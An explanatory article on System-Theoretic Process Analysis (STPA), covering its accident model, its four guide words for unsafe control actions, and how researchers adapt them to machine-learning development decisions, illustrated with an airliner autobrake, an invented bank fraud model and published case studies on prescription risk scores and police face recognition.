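# Applying STPA guide words to machine-learning development

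## What STPA is and how it finds unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems such as aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, in which software, machinery and people interact. The analyst lists the commands and decisions that control the system and applies four fixed prompts, called guide words, to each one. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon. More recently, researchers have applied similar prompts to the decisions people make while building machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

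STPA rests on a particular theory of why accidents happen, and the guide words are hard to follow without it.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, such as with a thicker wall or a barrier. The older methods of hazard analysis are based on this model, including Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail.

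Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that explaining accidents as chains of failures leaves out too much. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Every system has limits that its behaviour must respect, which she calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another, and toxic chemicals must stay inside the plant. In STAMP, an accident happens because one of these constraints was not adequately enforced. A broken part may be the reason, so the chain of failures is a special case, but a constraint can also go unenforced while every part meets its specification.

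The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a mild example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars even though no part of any car had failed. The ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived.

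The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, on 3 December 1999 is a more expensive case. The lander had to brake with its descent engines and cut them as soon as sensors in its legs detected contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded far above the surface, the movement produced a brief false signal, which was normal for that hardware, and the software stored it as a touchdown. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown data and shut the engines off. The lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. This reconstruction comes from the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by a special review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. The board had little doubt about the cause but could not confirm it, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

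Leveson holds that the lander's legs and software both performed as their requirements specified. The JPL Special Review Board wrote that the designers had meant the software to ignore early signals and that the programmers had not implemented this properly. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a failure. Leveson counts something as a failure only if it departs from its specified requirements, and according to Leveson and Thomas, the requirements never mentioned the false signals. One can accept the board's view of what the designers intended and still agree with Leveson that more reliable parts would not have saved the lander.

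The case is also a little awkward for STPA's advocates. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, John Thomas (2024), the handbook's co-author, blames the safety assessment. He writes that the assessors relied on failure-based methods and so overlooked the lack of a requirement that the software must not cut the thrusters without an active landing signal. Yet the board reports that, before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts had drawn up a fault tree (a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a loss) that included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its tests then satisfied the team. The older method therefore identified the right event, but nobody noticed the gap in the requirements.

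Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim much more for it in general. They say that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus others, at a lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops for evidence, but the claim needs more support than that.

### From losses to a control structure

The handbook divides STPA into four steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's automatic brakes as an example throughout all four steps.

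In step one, the analyst identifies losses, which are any outcomes the stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury, a damaged aircraft, an abandoned mission, leaked data or a ruined reputation. The analyst then works back from these losses to hazards. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Analysts separate the two because designers control only part of what produces a loss. For example, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on where people live. A nuclear plant's engineers have some control over the release but none over the wind, so the release is the hazard.

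"Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is hazard H-4 in the airliner example. "Brake failure" would not qualify, because it names one component and one cause, and an analyst who starts from a favourite cause easily misses the rest. "Aircraft in flight" would not qualify either, although it can certainly end in a loss, since nobody would build an aircraft in order to prevent it. The handbook recommends a list of no more than about seven to ten hazards and warns against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, as the list is supposed to explain what "unsafe" means. The analyst can then divide a hazard into narrower ones. Four of the sub-hazards of H-4 matter below:

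- H-4.1: the aircraft slows down too little on landing, after a rejected takeoff or while taxiing.
- H-4.2: uneven braking turns the aircraft towards other objects.
- H-4.3: the aircraft slows down during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which it is too late to abandon the takeoff.
- H-4.6: the aircraft gains too little speed during takeoff.

Negating each hazard gives a constraint for the designers to enforce. For example, if the hazard is that the aircraft decelerates after V1, the constraint is that the aircraft must not decelerate after V1.

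In step two, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller issues control actions, which are commands or decisions, to a controlled process and receives feedback, which is information about how that process is doing. Control actions run down the page and feedback runs up. The controller also has a process model, which is whatever it takes to be true of the process. Leveson and Thomas speak of the controller's "beliefs", whether the controller is software or a person.

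Thomas describes the Mars Polar Lander in these terms. The thruster software is the controller, and the lander is the controlled process. The control action is the command to disable the thrusters, and the feedback is the touchdown signal. The process model represented the lander as being on the ground when it was in the air.

On the airliner, the controller of interest is the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer between the flight crew and the wheel brakes. One of its functions, Autobrake, applies the brakes automatically after touchdown or a rejected takeoff if the crew has armed the unit. The BSCU is a controller for the brakes and a controlled process for the crew, and most boxes in a large control structure play both roles.

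The drawing can expose flaws before anyone applies a guide word. For instance, the BSCU needs wheel speeds to detect a skid and pulse the brakes. If no arrow carries wheel speeds to the BSCU, the designers have left out a necessary input. The drawing can also show that two controllers can send contradictory commands to the same brakes. The analyst can begin the next step before the design is finished, as soon as the drawing has one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

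### The four columns

The analyst applies the guide words in step three to find unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a command or decision, or the absence of one, that would lead to a hazard in a stated context, assuming worst-case surrounding conditions. The analyst makes a table with a row for each control action and a column for each of the four ways it can be unsafe.

The term "guide word" comes from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team applies words such as "more than", "less than" and "opposite" to each pipe in a plant's piping diagram and considers what would happen if the flow deviated in that way. Leveson kept the idea of fixed prompts but applied them to commands instead of physical quantities.

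The handbook's example has one row, for the command Brake. The row appears here as a column, with the handbook's column headings on the left.

| Column in the handbook | Unsafe control action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing causes hazard | UCA-1: Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the BSCU | H-4.1 |
| Providing causes hazard | UCA-2: Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
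| Providing causes hazard | UCA-5: Autobrake brakes too weakly during the landing roll | H-4.1 |
| Providing causes hazard | UCA-6: Autobrake brakes unevenly during the landing roll | H-4.1, H-4.2 |
| Too early, too late, out of order | UCA-3: Autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | UCA-4: Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | H-4.1 |

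The handbook deliberately marks the numbers in UCA-3 and UCA-4 as still to be determined. The designers decide later how many seconds are too many and what speed is slow enough.

The second column holds three entries of rather different kinds. In UCA-2 any braking at all is wrong. In UCA-5 braking is right and the amount is wrong, and in UCA-6 the direction is wrong. Leveson and Thomas treat amount and direction as subdivisions of "providing", which the analyst considers whenever a command carries a setting of some sort. The fourth column, by contrast, concerns duration alone. It applies to a command that goes on for some time, such as continuous braking. Had the designers given Autobrake two separate commands, Start Braking and Stop Braking, the fourth column would be empty and UCA-4 would move to the third, as a Stop command that came too early. (The versions of STPA for machine-learning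 development change this fourth column.)

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", presumably because a command is either absent or present, and if it is present, the fault must lie in the command itself, its timing or its duration. This means that no fifth category is missing, but it doesn't ensure that the analyst has thought of every situation that belongs in the four. Leveson mentions a procedure of Thomas's for finding these situations, in which the analyst goes through all combinations of the relevant conditions for each command.

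The contents of the table also depend on the hazards from step one. Leveson works through a fictional missile-defence system in which the hazard is an inadvertent launch. One of its commands, "fire enable", readies the launch station to accept orders to fire. If that command never comes, no missile launches, so she writes "not hazardous" in the first column. The system would still fail its mission, and if the analysts had counted that as a hazard, the same cell would have held a UCA.

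### Why a UCA needs a context

A well-formed UCA has five parts. The table below shows them for UCA-2 and for Thomas's Mars Polar Lander UCA, where H-1 refers to the lander's hazard.

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Link to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSCU Autobrake | provides | Brake | during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
| Thruster controller | provides | Disable Thruster | when the lander is in the air | H-1 |

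The source is the controller, and the type is the guide word. The fourth part, the context, is the condition that makes the action unsafe. Without it, "Autobrake provides Brake" only describes the unit doing its job. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have put a command into the design if it were unsafe in every context. The crew's command to switch off the BSCU has two entries that would contradict each other without their contexts. Not giving the command is hazardous when the brakes behave abnormally, and giving it is hazardous when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function.

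The context in an unsafe control action must describe the actual conditions, but beginners tend to write something else. Some write the outcome, as in "Autobrake provides Brake, resulting in a collision", which doesn't tell a designer when Autobrake should not brake. Others write the controller's mistaken belief, as in "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". Step four covers why the controller was wrong.

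According to the handbook, a UCA stays on the list even if a safeguard would catch it. UCA-1 therefore stays, although the crew can brake by hand. STPA is a worst-case method, the safeguard may not work, and nobody would deliberately design an Autobrake that fails to brake just because a backup exists. Once the list is complete, the analyst turns each UCA into a requirement by inverting it. For example, UCA-2 becomes the requirement that Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff.

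### Loss scenarios

Step four identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a good control action would fail to take effect.

For the first kind, the analyst works backwards from the UCA. The controller may have broken down, its decision rule may be faulty, or another controller may have sent it an unsafe command. The process model may also be wrong, and these cases are the most instructive. For UCA-1, in which Autobrake does not brake after landing, the handbook includes scenarios that can occur without any defective part. In one, the wheels momentarily stop turning while the anti-skid function is operating, the speed reading drops to zero, and the BSCU's process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped. In another, the wheels skim over water on a wet runway and turn too slowly for the BSCU to detect the touchdown.

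The second kind can occur without a UCA. The BSCU sends the command at the right moment but the brakes do not respond, perhaps because of a wiring error or a slow actuator. In 2011 Leveson put commands that were not followed under the first guide word, "not provided or not followed". The handbook moves them to step four, so the first column covers only commands that the controller never gave.

Step four is the least settled part of the method. Thomas quotes a complaint that the step "feels ad-hoc" compared with the orderly table of step three, and proposes a stricter procedure with four classes of scenario. In the first class, the analyst assumes that the feedback was correct and explains why the controller gave the unsafe command anyway. Thomas reports that the procedure often reveals previously unknown flaws but takes longer to teach.

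### Teams and managers as controllers

A diagram of commands can include people, even though they don't follow commands as reliably as working brakes and thrusters do. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, so a downward arrow from one box to another means that the first has a way of directing the second, whether or not the second complies.

In STPA, a controller makes purposeful decisions to reach a goal, usually with some authority over those below it and some duty to supervise them. Air traffic control is a controller even though pilots, who generally have to follow its instructions, may refuse one to keep the flight safe. Influence alone does not make someone a controller. A pilot who declares an emergency can make the whole control room respond at once, but the declaration counts as feedback because the pilot has no authority over the control room and does not manage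 the airspace. A manager who assigns priorities is a controller, and so is an airline that issues operating procedures.

An analyst who is unsure which way an arrow points need not worry much. If the diagram shows a control action as feedback, the analyst will miss it in step three, but step four covers missing and late feedback and should lead to the same scenario.

With control understood this way, the diagram can include people as well as machines. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) shows a chemical plant in which a corporate manager sets production goals for a plant manager, who approves or refuses the shutdowns that maintenance staff request. Another diagram shows a programme for testing self-driving cars, with programme managers, engineers, test planners and safety drivers all above the car. Refusing to shut the plant down for repairs is a control action, just as a braking command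 is, and an analyst can apply the same four guide words to it.

The people who develop a machine-learning system take decisions of this sort from the first day of a project to long after its release. Teams differ in how they divide the work, and they often return to an earlier stage, but the usual stages, each with one typical decision, are these:

- Framing the problem: what the model should predict, and for whom.
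- Collecting data: which dataset to use.
- Preparing data: what instructions to give the people who label the examples.
- Training: which measure of error the model should minimise.
- Evaluation: what score the model must reach before release.
- Deployment: at what threshold the model's output triggers an alarm or some other action.
- Monitoring: when to retrain the model or withdraw it.

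## What each guide word asks of a machine-learning development decision

The last column of the handbook's table, "stopped too soon, applied too long", suits an aircraft's brakes, which are applied for a period of time. It suits most machine-learning development decisions less well, because a team picks a dataset or an error measure once, and that choice has no duration.

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, replaced the column for actions stopped too soon or applied too long when they applied STPA to prescription risk scores and police face recognition. Their new column, "too low / too high", covers a control action that the team carries out "to excess or insufficient degree". They kept the other three, so the guide words for development decisions are not providing, providing, wrong timing, and too low or too high. The paper calls the change slight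 and refers readers to a later section for a description, but that section never mentions it. The change deserves a better defence, and it also has a drawback.

### Amount in place of duration

A development team spends much of its time setting quantities, such as how many examples to collect, how large a model to train, what score the model must reach before release, and how often to retrain it. Leveson and Thomas classify a wrong quantity under "providing", as with UCA-5, Autobrake's weak braking. This affects a few commands for a brake computer but a large part of the table for a development project, and an analyst who has already written something under "providing" can easily move on before considering the amount.

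A separate column also makes the analyst consider errors in both directions. For example, if a bank blocks every payment that a model scores above some threshold, a low threshold blocks honest customers' payments, while a high one lets thieves through. These errors harm different people, whose complaints reach different staff at the bank. A team that has recently dealt with one error is likely to think mainly about that one.

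The duration column would often be empty, but some development work continues over time and can be stopped too soon. A training program adjusts the model repeatedly on the same examples. If the team stops it too early, the model has not yet learned the patterns in the data, and if the team lets it run too long, the model may memorise individual examples and do worse on new ones. Testing can also end too soon. A bank that tests a new fraud model for two weeks in the middle of the month never sees how it handles the days when salaries arrive and rent goes out. Monitoring is especially vulnerable because it has no natural end, so it stops when the money runs out or when the engineer who read the reports moves to another project.

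The amount column is not a settled convention, since other work on AI has kept duration. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning components, still has the analyst consider whether an action is "prolonged, or stopped prematurely". *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which develops a guideline for analysing AI systems, keeps "applied too long or too briefly".

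### Whether the changed set is complete

Leveson and Thomas say their four types are complete but don't set out a proof, and the list has changed before. Early applications of STPA left out "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after a more systematic search found hazardous commands that analysts had missed. One way to test the changed set is to list the ways a command can be at fault and check which type, if any, covers each one.

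| Fault in the command | Handbook's column | Column after the change |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | Not providing | Not providing |
| It comes in a situation where no version of it is safe | Providing | Providing |
| Its amount is wrong | Providing | Too low or too high |
| Its direction or kind is wrong | Providing | Providing |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Too early, too late, out of order | Wrong timing |
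| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Stopped too soon, applied too long | No column of its own |

Decisions that are wrong in direction or kind fall under "providing". In development, the fault is more often one of kind, such as using a dataset from the wrong country, which can't be described as too low or too high.

Only the duration column is dropped, and an analyst can still find most duration faults under the other columns. If the team fixes a duration in advance, such as "test for two weeks", the analyst can treat it as a quantity that may be too low or too high. If the team decides when to stop as it goes along, the analyst can list stopping as a separate decision and consider whether it comes too early or too late. The handbook would treat a separate Stop Braking command the same way.

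The changed set can therefore cover everything the handbook's set covers, if the analyst remembers to list the decisions to stop. Jatho and colleagues list none in their tables. They consider whether the team monitors at all and whether it monitors often enough, but not when monitoring ends.

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) needs only two types to formally define a hazardous control action, provided and not provided. He treats timing as extra information about the situation. Under this definition, rearranging the columns cannot open a logical gap as long as those two types remain. But this is a weak kind of completeness, because the columns are there to help analysts think of cases, and an analyst without a duration column has one fewer reminder.

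Lapsed monitoring is the hardest case to recover, since often nobody decides to end it. Step four of STPA can help, because monitoring supplies feedback. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) applies the handbook's four columns to feedback and the controller's process model as well as to commands. One of its prompts concerns a process model that "stops updating too soon". With that prompt, a team would consider what happens when reports on a deployed model stop and everyone keeps assuming it performs as it did at release. Teams that drop duration from step three therefore have good reason to keep it in step four.

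### An invented bank

In this invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 card payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. A model scores each payment, and the bank blocks those that score above a threshold. From time to time, the fraud team retrains the model on the last 30 days of payments, which include 30,000 frauds.

Every payment in the training set needs a label, "fraud" or "legitimate". The bank labels a payment as fraud if a customer reports it and as legitimate if nobody does. Some customers notice a fraud within the hour, and others find it weeks later on a statement.

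In STPA's terms, the fraud team is the controller, the model is the controlled process, the control action is Retrain, and the customers' reports are feedback. The bank wants to avoid two losses, customers who lose money and customers who cannot pay for things. It has defined two hazards:

- H-1: the bank lets through more fraudulent payments than its limit allows.
- H-2: the bank blocks more legitimate payments than its limit allows.

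### Not providing

The analyst first looks for a situation in which harm could follow if the team does not take the decision. This means identifying what makes the decision necessary. Unlike a brake pad, a model does not wear out, so something in the world must have changed.

- UCA: the fraud team does not retrain the model when criminals have adopted a method that is missing from its training data [H-1].
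- Requirement: the fraud team must retrain the model when criminals have adopted a method that is missing from its training data.

The requirement differs from the UCA only in its verb, but it is useful because it can reveal missing feedback. The team can meet it only if they learn that criminals have changed their methods, so the control structure needs an arrow for that feedback. Thomas makes the general point that engineers cannot design a controller to act safely on a condition it has no knowledge of.

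A common mistake is to name a good practice and write only that its absence is dangerous. Some cells in Jatho and colleagues' tables contain only "Not providing is hazardous" and a hazard number. This is probably true, but it doesn't specify when a team must act. A team could meet the resulting requirement ("the team must retrain the model") by retraining once in ten years.

When a team leaves a software decision open, a default often takes effect. If nobody chooses a threshold, many programs use 0.5, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is. Jatho and colleagues similarly note that a team that sets no criteria for what enters its dataset has let everything in. So the analyst should find out what the default is and judge that.

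A retraining run that the team orders but that crashes overnight belongs in step four, not in this column.

### Providing

Under "providing", the analyst looks for a situation in which taking the decision would cause harm. This is often the hardest cell to fill, because development decisions tend to sound like good practice. Retraining a model on fresh data, for example, sounds so sensible that the analyst may be tempted to write "not applicable". Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to recheck every cell they mark this way.

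Jatho and colleagues considered a similar decision, whether to keep updating a database of faces, and found hazards in both options. The photographs go out of date without updates, but each update gives an attacker an opportunity. The invented bank has the same problem. Criminals who know that it retrains every month can open accounts and make small, ordinary purchases through them. These purchases harm nobody, so nobody reports them, and they enter the training set as legitimate. The model then learns to treat the accounts as legitimate before the criminals use them for theft.

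- UCA: the fraud team retrains the model on recent payments when criminals have been building up a good record on accounts that they intend to use for fraud [H-1].
- Requirement: the fraud team must not retrain the model on recent payments when criminals have been building up a good record on such accounts.

The context has to describe a situation where the decision itself is the problem. Waiting another month would not help the bank, because no reports will ever arrive.

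Here "must not" replaces the plain verb, and the team again cannot obey the requirement as written, because criminals hide what they are doing. Jatho and colleagues consider it a strength that such requirements are "solution neutral", meaning that they specify what control the system needs but not how to achieve it. The bank might screen new accounts before adding their payments to the training set, give those payments little weight, or exclude them for a year.

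Choices of the wrong kind also belong under "providing". Suppose the team instructs the training program to minimise the number of wrong decisions. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud. This measure of error is dangerous in this context because fraud is rare. It would be far less misleading if half of all payments were fraudulent.

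Words such as "wrong" and "inappropriate" can mislead in this column. *From Silos to Systems* summarises one UCA as developers choosing an "inappropriate safety filter threshold" for an image generator, but "inappropriate" only repeats that the choice is unsafe. Elsewhere, the paper explains that a badly designed filter has a threshold that admits too many harmful images or suppresses too much legitimate use. This explanation contains two UCAs, which both go under "too low or too high" in the changed guide words.

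### Wrong timing

A decision can be right in itself and still come too early, too late or out of order. The analyst has to specify the reference point for "early" or "late". For a brake, this is usually an event and a number of seconds, but for a development team it is more often something that other people have or have not yet done. *From Silos to Systems* reports that, in three case studies of AI systems, whether an action was unsafe often depended on its social setting and not purely on technical timing. At the bank, the right timing depends on how quickly customers read their statements.

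Suppose the team retrains the model as soon as the 30 days are over, when customers have reported 40% of the frauds. Then 12,000 frauds enter the training set with the right label and 18,000 are labeled as legitimate payments. If the team waits until customers have reported 95%, only 1,500 are mislabeled. The 18,000 wrong labels are just 0.06% of the 30 million payments, so a routine check of data quality might well miss them. But they are 60% of the frauds, the examples the model most needs to learn from.

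Testing on the same labels would not reveal the problem and could make a good model look bad. A perfect model would flag all 30,000 frauds, but 18,000 of them would be counted as false alarms because of the labels. The model's measured precision, the share of flagged payments that are labelled as fraud, would be 40%, when its true precision was 100%.

Waiting also has a drawback. If reports take 60 days to reach 95%, the old model has to deal with another 60,000 attempted frauds in that time. The analyst therefore writes two UCAs, using "TBD" as the handbook does, to mark a number still to be determined.

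- UCA, too early: the fraud team retrains the model on a month's payments when customers have reported fewer than 95% of the frauds among them [H-1].
- UCA, too late: the fraud team retrains the model more than TBD days after criminals adopt a new method [H-1].
- Requirements: the fraud team must not retrain on a month's payments until customers have reported 95% of the frauds among them, and it must retrain within TBD days of criminals adopting a new method.

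Inverting a timing fault gives a time limit, and two such limits can conflict. If the bank can tolerate a new fraud method for only 30 days and the reports take 60, no schedule satisfies both. The bank then has to get its labels faster, for example by having investigators call customers about doubtful payments. Calling about random payments would find few frauds, since only about ten in 10,000 payments are fraudulent.

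The most common mistake here is to write only "too early", which gives the designers nothing to build. Another is to include the team's error in the context, as in "retrains when it wrongly assumes that the reports are in". That error belongs in step four, where the analyst can examine how the team uses older months, for which nearly all the reports have arrived, to estimate what share of frauds has been reported.

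The order of decisions can matter even when their exact dates don't. Jatho and colleagues give the example of a team that defines its problem only after building the model. Such a team will almost inevitably define a problem that its model happens to solve.

The timing column overlaps with neighbouring columns, but this is harmless because finding a case twice takes an analyst little extra time. In Thomas's train-door example, the timing column includes doors opening before the train has stopped. He notes that this is the same case as doors opening while the train is moving, which he has already listed under "providing".

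### Too low or too high

To apply this guide word, the analyst needs a quantity that the team sets, such as the share of recent payments in the bank's training set. The team can mix payments from the last 30 days with older ones, whose labels are now complete. Assume that the training set contains 30 million payments, that 0.1% of both old and recent payments are fraudulent, and that customers have so far reported 40% of the recent frauds.

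| Share of recent payments | Recent frauds with the label "fraud" | Recent frauds with the label "legitimate" | Wrong labels as a share of all frauds in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 1,800 | 6% |
| 50% | 6,000 | 9,000 | 30% |
| 100% | 12,000 | 18,000 | 60% |

A low share of recent payments keeps the labels clean but gives the model few examples of anything new. If a new method accounts for 5% of recent frauds, and customers report it as fast as any other, a set with 10% recent payments contains 60 correctly labelled examples of it, while a set of only recent payments contains 600. A high share can cause trouble even when the labels are complete. If the last 30 days fell in December, a model trained on them alone may learn that people buy expensive gifts in distant shops, and then flag ordinary January spending as suspicious.

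- UCA, too low: the fraud team sets the share of recent payments below TBD% when criminals have adopted a new method [H-1].
- UCA, too high: the fraud team sets the share above TBD% when customers have reported fewer than 95% of the recent frauds [H-1].
- UCA, too high: the fraud team sets the share above TBD% when the last 30 days fell in an unusual season [H-2].

Inverting each of these gives a lower or upper limit that applies in its context, such as "the fraud team must not set the share above TBD% when the last 30 days fell in an unusual season". The analysis does not supply the numbers, so the team has to find them by experiment, using the contexts to decide which experiments to run.

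The table also shows why amount and timing need separate columns. Changing the share of recent payments leaves the ratio of right to wrong labels among recent frauds at two to three. The new method occurs only in recent payments, so three in five examples of it are labeled "legitimate" whatever share the team chooses. Only better labels improve the ratio. Once customers have reported 95% of the frauds, a set with 50% recent payments contains 14,250 correctly labeled recent frauds and 750 mislabeled ones.

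"Too high" is meaningful only once the analyst has said what the quantity measures and what raising it does. In one cell, Jatho and colleagues treat the threshold for a face match together with a number k, presumably the number of candidate faces the system returns. They write that too low a value leads to missed matches and too high a value to false ones. This is correct for k, but reversed for the threshold if it is a minimum degree of similarity, because a lower minimum lets more wrong faces through.

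### Listing every context

Thomas explains his procedure for finding every dangerous context with a computer that controls the doors of a train. The hazards are doors that close on a person, doors that open away from a platform, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. The analyst works through these steps:

1. Choose a controller and one of its commands, such as Open Doors.
2. Take from the hazards the conditions that matter. Here they are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform.
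3. List every combination of these conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each one is a context.
4. For each context, decide whether the command is hazardous if it comes at all, if it comes too early and if it comes too late.
5. Make a second table in the same way for contexts in which the command does not come.

Some conditions don't matter in every context. Once a train has stopped in an emergency, for example, it no longer matters whether it is at a platform. Thomas's first table therefore covers its eight contexts in only five rows.

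He also gives the method a formal version. A hazardous control action consists of four items, (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is the type (provided or not provided), CA is the control action and C is the context. The hazard it leads to must be on the list from step one of STPA. Given the controllers, commands, conditions and possible values, a program can generate every combination of the four items. Engineers then delete the harmless ones, which Thomas calls "a trimming exercise". What remains determines R(S, CA, C), a function that is true when controller S has to give command CA in context C:

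- If giving the command in context C leads to a hazard, R must be false.
- If withholding the command in context C leads to a hazard, R must be true.
- If both lead to a hazard, no R will do, and the design or its requirements contain a flaw.

A program can detect the third case but cannot resolve it. For example, if fire breaks out on a moving train, passengers may be harmed whether the doors open or stay shut. Thomas suggests looking for a solution outside the door computer, such as a way through to the next carriage.

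The invented bank can use the same method for Retrain, with three conditions from the UCAs above.

| New fraud method? | 95% of frauds reported? | Accounts with a planted record? | Hazardous to retrain? | Hazardous not to retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
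| Yes | No | Either | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows, which cover three of the eight contexts, the bank has no safe option. Worse, a new method and incomplete reports will usually occur together, because a method that appeared last week has had little time to generate reports. The guide words produced both requirements separately, but the conflict is much easier to see in the table. The bank could use a temporary rule to block payments resembling the new method, so that the team can leave the model unchanged until the labels arrive.

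Thomas writes that the engineers need only remove items from the generated list, never add any. This is true only if they started with the right conditions. The train's hazards involve platforms and emergencies, so the conditions can be read almost directly from them. The bank's hazards involve only payments that it wrongly allows or blocks. Nothing in them points to late reports or planted accounts, so a team that had never heard of either would produce a complete table that left both out. Much of the difficulty in machine-learning development therefore lies in the second step, where the method helps least.

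The method also multiplies the work. Jatho and colleagues list six control actions for framing the face-recognition problem and choosing its data. Applying the four guide words to each action gives 24 prompts, which take two hours at five minutes each. If three yes-or-no conditions bear on every action, each prompt splits into eight, making 192 prompts and sixteen hours of work. Every further condition doubles the total, so ten conditions in all would produce 24,576 prompts, or about a working year.

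Few analyses would get that far, since conditions drop out and many matter to only one or two decisions. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) accordingly describes a separate context table for each control action, and mentions software that supports the analysis. Even so, a common objection to STPA is that it takes too long. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* cites earlier research that found the method potentially useful but too slow for rapid development. A team short of time can go through the 24 prompts first, then draw up context tables only for decisions like Retrain, where both acting and not acting turned out to be hazardous.

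## Prescription risk scores and police face recognition: the development team as one controller

The four guide words in this form come from two case studies published in February 2023 by Jatho and colleagues, five computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School. One concerns a score that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse prescription drugs, and the other concerns software that police use to search a large collection of photographs for a suspect's face. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues had already described the prescription case in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

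The researchers wanted to know whether STPA, a method developed to analyze accidents such as crashes and explosions, could also find social harms, such as a wrongful arrest or a patient in pain whom no doctor will treat. In both cases they represented the development team as a single controller and its decisions as control actions. Their tables contain some good discoveries, but an analyst could have filled in many of the cells without discovering anything.

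### Two teams and their public documents

Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analysed the prescription score. Four machine-learning researchers and the same STPA expert analysed face recognition. Three of the researchers worked on both cases. Everyone on both teams prepared by reading Leveson's book and the handbook and watching Thomas's training videos.

Neither team included a doctor, a pharmacist or a police investigator. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that STPA's results depend on what the analysts know, "much more so than a conventional safety analysis effort". They say the sociologist improved both analyses, but the face-recognition team had no sociologist, so the benefit to that analysis presumably came through colleagues who had worked on the first case.

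The teams also had no access to the real systems or their data. For the prescription score, they used state user manuals, pharmacy workflows, legal references, training documents and published research that had rebuilt similar models. For face recognition, they used patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and public documentation of the software.

Jatho and colleagues consider these documents sufficient because STPA works from the top down. This is reasonable for drawing a control structure, since a manual usually explains who sees the score and when. It is less convincing for unsafe control actions, which need a context. An outsider can write that a threshold might be too high, but whether a particular value is too high usually depends on the data and on the habits of the people who use the system.

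### The prescription score

Jatho and colleagues report that all 50 US states mandate prescription drug monitoring programmes to curb addiction, misuse and overdose deaths. In an informal search, they found that 27 of 51 programmes, including the District of Columbia's in the total, used a machine-learning risk score. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to use one. Doctors and pharmacists consult the score when writing or filling certain prescriptions, and in many places the same vendor supplies it.

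The team first listed more than 30 losses and then merged them into five groups:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- unequal benefits and harms between social groups
- social and economic injury, such as a lost job or a damaged reputation
- worse healthcare, including doctors who abandon patients
- coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, as when a patient who cannot get a prescription buys drugs illegally.

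It then identified 11 hazards, numbered from 1 to 10 with number 3 split in two.

| Number | Hazard |
|---|---|
| H1, H2 | Over-prescribing; under-prescribing |
| H3A, H3B | A patient's score is inappropriately high; inappropriately low |
| H4 | The score leaks |
| H5 | The data are faulty or biased |
| H6 | A patient is left without a doctor |
| H7 | A patient does not get the most effective treatment |
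| H8 | A patient gives up on the medical system |
| H9, H10 | Too many false positives; too many false negatives |

Leveson and Thomas would probably object to some of these hazards. "Biased data" is one cause of a hazard, like "brake failure" in the airliner example, and abandonment is listed as both a loss and a hazard. An analyst who lists a loss as a hazard has skipped the part that the designers could have controlled.

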